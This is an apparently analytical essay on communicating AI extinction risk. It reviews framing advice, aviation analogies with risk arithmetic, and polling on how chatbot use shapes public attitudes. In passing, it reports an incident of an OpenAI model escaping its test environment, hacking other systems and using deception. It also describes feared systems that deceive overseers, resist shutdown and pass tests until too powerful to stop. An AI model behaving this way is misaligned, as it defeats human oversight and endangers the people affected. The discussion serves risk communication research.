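*From Catastrophic to Concrete* advises campaigners against building a popular movement around extinction and suggests they start with jobs, children and relationships. It offers three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI. The first explanation fits poorly with the Zurich results, because if most people avoided reminders of death, headlines about catastrophe should not have raised their estimate of what AI could do.

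A simpler explanation is that some people don't believe the claim. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought extinction risk was "massively overblown" and would not join a movement about it, but would join one against AI's current harms. A campaign that opens with extinction immediately loses such people, including some who would support the same laws.

The advice also assumes that laws passed for other reasons would reduce the risk of extinction. Safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability might do so, even if the motive was to protect teenagers from chatbots. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that politicians might stop at age limits and warning labels, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

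Advice to be concrete is also common outside the debate about extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends using real examples of harm to communities, especially marginalised ones. However, it aims to make people see AI as a matter of social justice, so it offers little guidance on discussing extinction.

By the summer of 2026, campaigners had a concrete example that was relevant to loss of control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals continuously rated a script as they listened. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped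 its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future catastrophe as scaremongering.

This is weak evidence of how much the incident mattered. Different people took part in each round, Engagious gives no figures for the change, and it had also rewritten other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result fits what Ward and colleagues found about vividness, and it suggests that extinction may do badly in message tests partly because campaigners usually present it as a prediction. The successful script also followed part of the older advice by opening with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, and turning to catastrophe only after describing the incident.

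Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing and an emergency off switch. A campaign for them may not need to convince people that extinction is likely.

The wide attention to the warnings of September 2026 weakens one argument for avoiding the subject of extinction, that the public won't listen. But it doesn't show that people will act on the warnings, and nobody has published a repeat of the American or British test since then. In the November elections, hardly anyone said AI had decided their vote, while campaigns against local data centres won almost everywhere. For someone collecting signatures, the evidence still favours opening with a harm people recognise. It doesn't support leaving extinction out altogether, since people need to hear the argument to be persuaded by it, and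 no study has shown that warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms by much.

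## The comparison with aircraft and early aviation

Few people have an intuitive sense of what a 10% chance of extinction means, so writers often compare AI with aircraft. Campaigners make researchers' estimates sound intolerable by asking whether anyone would board a plane that half its engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing. Sceptics reply that asking about superhuman AI today is like asking about jumbo jets in 1903, which makes the estimates sound worthless. Both comparisons leave out something important, and no published experiment appears to have tested how much either one changes people's minds.

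### Boarding the plane

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times on 24 March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) ask readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. They ask, "Would you still board?" They then cite the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which half of one small group of researchers put the risk from AI at 10% or more, and warn that technology companies are in a "race to put all of humanity on that plane". According to Sundin, Harris, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, with Aza Raskin, also made the survey figure the main argument of a popular talk.

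The three writers wanted time for safety checks like those drug companies must carry out, but they did not argue against ever flying. They accepted that AI might help defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis.

The comparison returned in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios likened him to an imaginary head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

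The newer version fits the facts better in two ways. Hubinger works for a company that builds the most capable systems, whereas AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, most of whom had presumably never worked on such a system. The newer version also places the danger in "the next generation of aircraft" rather than the plane at the gate. But it relies on one person's opinion, which is much easier to dismiss than the opinion of half an engineering team.

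### A 10% risk and an ordinary flight

Real flights are so safe that the number in the analogy is hard to grasp. The IATA (2026) safety report, from the main trade association of the world's airlines, counts eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. Some people survive fatal accidents, so IATA's "fatality risk" is a closer match for the analogy. It measures a passenger's exposure to an accident with no survivors, counting an accident that kills half the people on board as half an accident. This risk averaged 0.12 per million flights between 2021 and 2025.

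A 10% risk of death is more than 800,000 times the average risk of dying on a flight. At that average rate, a person would have to take one flight a day for about 2,400 years to reach a 10% chance of dying. If every flight in 2025 had carried a 10% risk of crashing, more than 10,000 planes would have crashed every day.

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, covers only scheduled flights and reports four fatal accidents in 2025, half of IATA's total. A comparison with 10% is practically the same with either count.

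A more serious problem with the comparison is that the risks cover different lengths of time. A flight lasts a few hours, Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and the survey question behind the original analogy had no deadline. The table converts a 10% chance over ten years into a daily risk, assuming for simplicity that the danger is the same every day.

| Exposure | Chance of death |
|---|---|
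| One flight, 2021–2025 average | 0.12 in a million |
| One flight, 2025 | 0.17 in a million |
| One day, if extinction has a 10% chance over ten years | 29 in a million |
| One flight on the plane in the analogy | 100,000 in a million |

By this calculation, Hubinger's estimate implies that each day is about as dangerous as 240 ordinary flights. If the same 10% risk were spread over a century, each day would be as dangerous as 24 flights. Both risks are far higher than any airline passenger accepts, but much lower than the analogy suggests to someone who pictures a single flight.

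These figures measure only the risk to an individual. The worst air accident of 2025 killed 241 people on board, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent future generations from being born.

### Does the plane exist, and can anyone refuse to board?

The analogy assumes that the plane exists, that its engineers know how likely it is to fail, that passengers can refuse to board, and that those who refuse miss only an ordinary trip.

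Sundin disputed the first assumption in 2023, arguing that nobody knew how to build an AI much smarter than people, so there was no plane or even a blueprint for one. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that AI models were not capable of planning or real reasoning. He thought the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

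This objection is weaker now. Axios described large advances over the previous year in AI's ability to work unsupervised, break into computer systems and speed up AI research. Superintelligence still doesn't exist, though, so in the aviation comparison people are deciding whether to let companies build the next plane. LeCun's answer, quoted in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), was "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." Campaigners would agree that companies should do this, but they doubt that a company would stop while its competitors carried on, or that its engineers would recognise the danger in time.

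The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the comparison "wildly misleading" soon after the essay appeared. He considered the AI estimates made-up numbers, whereas estimates of flight safety rest on well-understood physics and a great deal of data. He is right that the two kinds of estimate have little in common. AI researchers disagree because they have no test results to check. If half of a plane's engineers expected a 10% chance of a crash, they would probably have found a particular fault, and the other half could check the same test results.

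The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a 10% estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Axios notes that inside an AI company, such an estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Passengers would be as unwilling to board a plane if an engineer said "I have no idea whether this plane will crash" as they would if the engineer put the chance at 10%.

Giansiracusa also suspected AI experts of bias because they benefit when AI seems more powerful than it is, whereas airlines don't gain by telling passengers that flying is risky. That suspicion is more plausible for company executives than for academics who answer a survey, although academics also gain when their field seems important.

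The third assumption is also wrong, which makes the analogy understate the problem. A nervous passenger can stay at home, but if AI caused extinction, people who had never used it would die too. Harari and colleagues acknowledged this by putting all of humanity on the plane, but only after asking readers whether they would board it themselves. Someone who would refuse a 10% risk for themselves might still doubt their right to stop others from taking it. But nobody can take a risk of extinction alone, so the question becomes what risk a few companies may impose on everyone, and governments can still refuse it on everyone's behalf.

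The last assumption makes the analogy too harsh. People turn down a dangerous holiday flight because they lose little by staying home. A patient whose only hope is a hospital overseas might sensibly accept a 10% risk of a crash, and AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill many of the people now alive. The essay answers that no amount of benefit matters "if the foundation collapses". That is too strong, since people accept operations that might kill them. A better answer is that the flight could be delayed for repairs. Some people would die in the meantime, so whether to wait depends on how long the repairs would take and how much they would lower the risk.

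Protection from other disasters is unlikely to justify a 10% risk either. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% from all causes, including AI. If that is roughly right, even an AI that removed every other danger to human survival would eliminate a risk well below 10%.

### Asking the Wright brothers about jumbo jets

In another comparison from aviation, Sundin wrote that asking AI researchers about the existential risk from human-level AI is like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the risks of a jumbo jet. In 1903 people could imagine such an aircraft, but nobody had any idea how to build one.

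LeCun has made similar remarks with different dates. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Turbojets did not exist then, he said, and engineers eventually made them extremely reliable. In the Financial Times interview four months later, he argued that regulating the most advanced AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet.

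The remark about 1930 is a good argument, but only about engineering. Engineers can't test a design that doesn't exist, and much of what makes a jet safe depends on details nobody could have foreseen. The remark about 1925 doesn't follow from it. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, before there were jets, so inspectors and rules were already in place when jet airliners arrived. A government could likewise regulate the AI systems that exist now without knowing how the next ones will work.

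LeCun had already argued about this history with Elon Musk in the spring of 2023, as Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Draws Startling Parallel Between AI And Airplane Crashes*. LeCun asked why AI engineers should be more scared of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Musk replied that planes crashed often until the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. LeCun answered that this had taken 50 years. Musk left out the earlier rules, but LeCun's answer undermines his own reassurance, because 50 years of frequent crashes is a discouraging precedent if a single failure could kill everyone.

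The Wright brothers could not have estimated how often a jumbo jet would crash, but they could not have promised that it would be safe either. Readers find the comparison with early aviation reassuring because they know that jets became safe. In October of 1930, the year LeCun chose, the British airship R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people, and Britain gave up on passenger airships. A person in 1930 could not have known that jets would succeed and airships would fail.

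The time scales differ too. The jumbo jet entered service more than 60 years after the first flight. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, only 24 years later. If they are right, many of those now working on AI will still be working when that happens, and asking them about the danger is much less odd.

LeCun still reasons from earlier technologies. In May 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between past technological revolutions and this one. He was talking about jobs, where the comparison is stronger than it is for extinction risk because economists can study many earlier waves of automation. LeCun expects that machines will one day be more intelligent than the people who run them, and no earlier technology offers evidence about such machines.

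### Learning from crashes

The main reply to LeCun is about how flying became safe. Ask the Pilot's *Counting Up, Counting Down* reports that 27 major accidents killed almost 2,500 people in 1985, more than 30 years after jets began carrying passengers. That total includes the bombing of an Air India flight, but it is about six times the 394 deaths that IATA counted on board aircraft in 2025. The fatal accident rate is still falling, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

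ICAO credits this progress partly to learning from accidents. When a plane crashes, investigators examine the wreckage and publish what they find, and airlines and manufacturers change their aircraft, training or procedures. But IATA found that countries completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. In Africa the share was 19%, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at about six times the world average. Weak regulators could explain both, so these figures don't prove that missing reports cause crashes.

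Engineers made aircraft safer by learning from crashes. Each crash killed at most several hundred people, so others could investigate it and improve later planes. Nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. If AI can cause extinction, its engineers, unlike aircraft engineers, have to prevent the worst failure without learning from an earlier one.

Defenders of the early aviation comparison can answer that AI will probably fail on a small scale first. Such failures have already begun. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026, and nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a deadly or very costly accident by 2050, which they consider far more likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, there will probably be smaller disasters to learn from.

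Such disasters would teach more if they had the same causes as the large one. A crack in a wing grows the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. But Axios lists, among the dangers that researchers fear, a system that deceives its overseers and resists attempts to shut it down. Such a system might pass every test until it was too powerful to stop, so its good record would be misleading. Learning also takes time. Aviation had decades between one generation of aircraft and the next, while AI that improved itself faster than people could follow might leave no time to apply the lessons of one failure before the next one.

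*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI developers can learn from past technological disasters, and rejects the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented from scratch. It attributes disasters to the way machines, organisations and economic pressures interact, and holds that safety measures can reduce the risk but never remove it. That is useful advice for the accidents the forecasters expect. The paper also declines to consider risks from hypothetical future inventions, partly because they draw attention away from systems already in use. But a residual risk that is tolerable when the worst outcome is a plane crash is much harder to accept when the worst outcome is extinction, and declining to discuss extinction does not show that it is impossible.

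### Why the same estimate feels different

Both comparisons use the same 10% figure from a researcher, but they put the reader in different positions. The question about boarding makes the reader a passenger, who cannot fly the plane and would probably die with everyone else if it failed. People most dread risks that involve mass death and a lack of control. The reader's only control is to refuse to board, and in the imagined scene they would lose only a trip by refusing.

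The question about the Wright brothers does not put the reader in danger. Skilled engineers are in charge, most of the pilots who died had chosen to fly, and the events happened long ago. People accept a risk more easily when it is controlled or chosen, and when they know that things turned out well. The theory therefore predicts that someone who hears the aircraft comparison will find a 10% risk outrageous, while someone who hears the Wright brothers comparison will see little reason for concern.

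A person facing extinction from AI is in neither position, because they have less choice than the passenger and do not know how it will end. By the theory's measures, the real situation should be more dreadful than the imagined flight. It may still feel less dreadful, because most people have been through turbulence on a plane, while a superintelligence is an abstract danger that nobody has experienced.

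Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology they were judging. Comparing a risk estimate to a plane crash may make it more alarming, even if the number meant little by itself. The format could also matter slightly, since odds tend to sound riskier than percentages and Axios wrote "one-in-10" where the original essay had a percentage.

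### Experiments on analogies and metaphors

These predictions about the two aircraft comparisons have not been tested. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports the closest experiment on AI. Participants in a nationally representative online survey saw different descriptions of AI, some with pictures, and were asked whether they supported developing, funding or banning it. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The pictures, which included menacing robots from films, made no difference by themselves but changed the effect of the text.

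Like the plane comparison, "Pandora's box" suggests an action that nobody can undo. But the experiment compared a hopeful description with a threatening one, while the two aircraft comparisons differ in other ways. The experiment also measured support for AI rather than how likely people thought a disaster was, and hearing about Pandora could lower a person's support without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

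Metaphors have also changed opinions on other subjects. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, cites experiments in which calling crime a "virus" or a "beast" changed which policies people preferred. These experiments, too, measured preferences rather than estimates of danger. None of these results can be used to estimate the size of the plane analogy's effect.

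The analogy could also persuade some people and not others. It relies on the authority of engineers, and conservatives were not convinced when Engagious tested a script built on warnings from the heads of AI companies. That result may not apply to the analogy, however, because company heads are not engineers and the script did not mention a plane.

A survey experiment could test the effect of these comparisons directly and inexpensively. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) studied analogies about nuclear power by surveying 2,544 US adults. A survey of that size could show everyone the same sentence about AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. One randomly chosen group would also read the question about boarding a plane, another would read about the Wright brothers, and a third would read nothing more. Participants could answer questions both before and after reading,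 as they did in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Researchers would need to ask separately how likely people think extinction is, how worried they are and what they want governments to do. The plane comparison might well change the second and third answers but not the first, since it gives people no new information about AI.

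## How familiar AI products shape what people expect

The aircraft comparison relies on a danger everyone can picture, but most people's own experience of AI is with something that looks harmless, such as a chatbot that drafts emails or a speaker that plays music. This may be why some find talk of extinction implausible. The explanation assumes that people think of such products when they hear "AI", that using them makes AI seem less dangerous, and that people expect future systems to be much like them. Many people do picture chatbots, and heavy users have a better opinion of AI than non-users. But heavy users expect just as much harm to jobs and privacy as non-users do, and concern about extinction was about as common in spring 2026 as three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

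### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Americans associated AI with talking products and robots well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey that showed 2,000 US adults ten technologies that all used AI or machine learning. The survey asked about a quarter of them, chosen at random, which ones used "artificial intelligence", and asked the rest about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Among those asked about artificial intelligence, majorities picked social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and autonomous drones (54%). Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

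Zhang and Dafoe suggest this could be the "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. If so, the most familiar products have little influence on AI's image, because people no longer count them as AI. However, Siri was also commonplace in 2018 and most people still considered it AI, so whether a product talks or moves by itself may matter more. Some respondents also weren't paying attention, since only 62% of those asked about "robotics" picked "social robots".

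The FrameWorks Institute found that people hold several conflicting ideas of AI at once. They see it as a convenience, a luxury only some can afford, and a rival to humankind. When the institute asked 250 people to define AI in their own words, some described computation or something that humans program, while others described a sentient, autonomous entity. The institute published this work in 2026 but collected the data between July 2022 and August 2024, when chatbots were much less widely used.

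Films probably help make AI seem threatening. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not remember a film that portrayed smartphones as a threat.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a survey by the firm Second Raven, asked 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini, and 64% had considered only AI's effects on individuals. In that group, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

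Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. That is too strong, because respondents gave their verdict first and explained it afterwards. Someone who already disliked AI may have brought up society because it offered more to complain about. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, avoided this problem by asking everyone about both society and themselves. It found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. The gap in negative answers was nine points, compared with 29 in Second Raven's survey.

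Even the smaller gap shows that some people who expect AI to be good for them don't expect it to be good for everyone. Similarly, in the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. So people who have pleasant experiences with a chatbot may still worry about dangers to society, including extinction.

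### Whether use makes AI seem less dangerous

In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues tested whether familiar AI products are reassuring by randomly choosing who saw pictures of them. They gave 1,936 US adults a definition of AI, and most participants also saw one or both of two short texts. One said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The other, the "Pandora's box" description, warned that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants also saw pictures of an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, others saw two real personal robots, and others saw menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

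On average, the difference in support for AI between people who saw the smart speaker and people who saw the Terminator was small enough to be due to chance. If familiar products made AI seem safe, the smart speaker group should have been more supportive. The pictures mattered only in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 4, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film machines with the warning. This gap of about half a point is well above the 0.18 points that separated the two texts overall, but comparing the highest and lowest of 16 groups exaggerates the effect.

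Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures alone may not have led people to a particular view of AI. Seeing a photograph of a smart speaker is also a weak substitute for using one for years. Everyone also read a definition that described computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have counteracted the reassuring pictures.

Describing AI as an ordinary tool seems to calm people. In FrameWorks' interviews and focus groups, participants who had argued that AI might take over seemed reassured after reading that it processes data and is not conscious. The institute recommends this definition partly because it reduces existential fears. But the reassurance is poorly founded, since a system doesn't have to be conscious to resist being switched off. Participants were also responding to a written definition rather than to their use of a product.

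Surveys that compare users with non-users are more common than experiments. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 how often they had used AI in the past month. Non-users answered "never", light users answered between once and "a few times", and heavy users answered "many times" or "almost every day".

| Expected impact over the next ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
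|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were far more positive about AI overall, but they expected as much damage to jobs and privacy as people who never used it. They seem to be more positive because they see more benefits. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected AI to be good for medical research. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. Using a chatbot can show someone that AI helps them learn, but it offers little evidence about whether AI will destroy jobs or humanity, so fear of extinction may be as unrelated to use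 as fear of job losses is.

The contrast between light users and non-users is less reliable. In the earlier survey, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users expected a negative impact on the country. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most non-users were negative about generative AI's impact while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive, but non-users made up only 6.5% of its sample.

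People choose whether to use AI, and that choice alone could explain why heavy users view it less negatively than non-users. In 2025, Gallup found that 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, while 35% planned to embrace it quickly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 think AI will be bad for the country. A quarter of those 400 and half of the other 600 become heavy users. Of the 400 heavy users, 100 (25%) then have a negative view, compared with 300 (50%) of the remaining 600 people. This 25-point gap is as large as the one between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind.

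Using AI could still improve people's opinions of it, and a job that involves AI could affect both how much they use it and what they think of it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a random group free access to a good AI system and questioning everyone again months later. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, but didn't state in its report whether those who started using AI in between became more positive.

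Younger Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, but they are also more pessimistic about AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, Pew found that 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the under-30s expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, and worry about those careers may outweigh any reassurance they get from using the products.

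People who say they know a lot about AI are more worried about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% to 3%). Some of their knowledge presumably came from the news, where they would have heard both warnings and promises about AI.

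Only one of these comparisons comes close to addressing extinction from AI. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Working in the industry is a rough measure of familiarity with AI, and the question covered any technology, but the result gives no sign that familiarity reduces this fear.

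### Public concern as chatbots spread

If using AI products reliably made people less worried, concern should have fallen as the products spread. The table compares answers to Pew's question about the growing use of AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2026) with the share of adults who used ChatGPT in separate Pew surveys from the same years.

| Date of opinion survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Used ChatGPT |
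|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | No figure |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, and almost the whole increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The change of wording after 2021 can't explain the jump, because Pew used the new wording in December 2022 and still found only 38%. ChatGPT was new and fewer than one adult in five had used it, so much of the extra concern probably came from what people heard about AI rather than from using it. Over the next three years, ChatGPT use more than doubled, but concern hardly changed.

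These figures rule out the simple claim that public concern falls as more people get to know the products. Using the products could still calm individuals if news about jobs or data centres alarmed people at the same time. The figures also don't show that chatbots caused the concern.

If using AI reassures young adults, the effect has been too weak to stop their concern from rising. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots least, the share was 59% in both years.

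Pew's question is about daily life, so it could miss a change in beliefs about extinction. But YouGov's polls on extinction had a similar result, with almost the same level of concern in the spring of 2026 as in April 2023. Concern dipped in late 2024, as we would expect if familiarity with AI calmed people, but it recovered while ChatGPT use was growing faster than before.

The early internet caused less alarm at a similar stage. In a 1999 Pew poll that Yam described to Wiblin, when about 40% of Americans were online, 62% said they liked having access to so much information, and one of the complaints was about slow connections. Yam's explanation is that people chose to go online, whereas they often encounter AI without choosing to or even knowing it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than used a chatbot. People dread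 risks more when they can't avoid them, so AI may worry them more when they haven't chosen to use it.

### Reasoning from today's AI to tomorrow's

People could find their chatbot harmless and still fear what comes next. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey suggests that many Americans did not expect AI to remain at the level of Siri. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that machines would be better than the typical person at almost every economically important task by 2028. Some respondents may have chosen a number near the middle because they had no idea, but people who assumed that AI would stay limited would probably have given a lower one. Respondents thought AI less likely to cause serious global harm within ten years than almost any other danger on a list of 15, but 12% thought such advanced machines would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction.

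People who supported developing AI still tended to support developing the more advanced machines. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two, though support for the advanced machines was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. People may have reasoned from the AI they knew to the AI they imagined, or a general liking for technology may have influenced both answers.

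People may expect progress but underestimate how fast it can be. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every six months, starting at one hour. After six months it can complete a two-hour task, and after five years a 1,024-hour task. Someone who saw the first increase and expected another hour every six months would predict only 11 hours. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites experiments in which people made this kind of error, including educated people who knew about the bias. It argues that this bias makes forecasts of AI improving itself feel unrealistic to the public.

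The experiments did not involve forecasts of AI, but some survey results are consistent with the idea. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said more slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public also expects slower progress than experts do. But people can expect slow progress for other reasons, such as doubts about company claims, and the bias would mislead them only if AI keeps improving exponentially. Familiarity with today's products doesn't seem to lower expectations, since Anthropic found that Americans who regularly used AI at work expected more of it by 2030 than those who had never used it.

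There is also a reasonable case for trusting everyday experience. People who use a chatbot every day see failures that a company would leave out of a demonstration, and they learn which tasks it can't be trusted with. Many users have learned to be careful. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Yam described a camp that expects people to come to see AI as a tool like the calculator, which critics once said made people lazy but schools now accept even in advanced mathematics.

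Experience with a product is a good guide to what it can do now but a poor guide to the limits of AI, because people rarely see the most capable systems and a chatbot that fails at one task may be excellent at another. That experience also goes out of date. The person who dismissed the CAIS statement because nothing had happened since 1984 was relying on 39 years that were little help in predicting even the next three. Wiblin thought many worries would fade if AI remained an assistant, but not if it improved until people had no clear role in the work or the decisions. People can't learn which of these will happen by using an assistant.

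People who judge AI by its mistakes may still think it is harmful. After seeing a chatbot invent a quotation, one user may decide that AI is too stupid to threaten humanity, while another may decide that it is too unreliable to be given any power. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave, in their own words, for calling AI unsafe were that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough.
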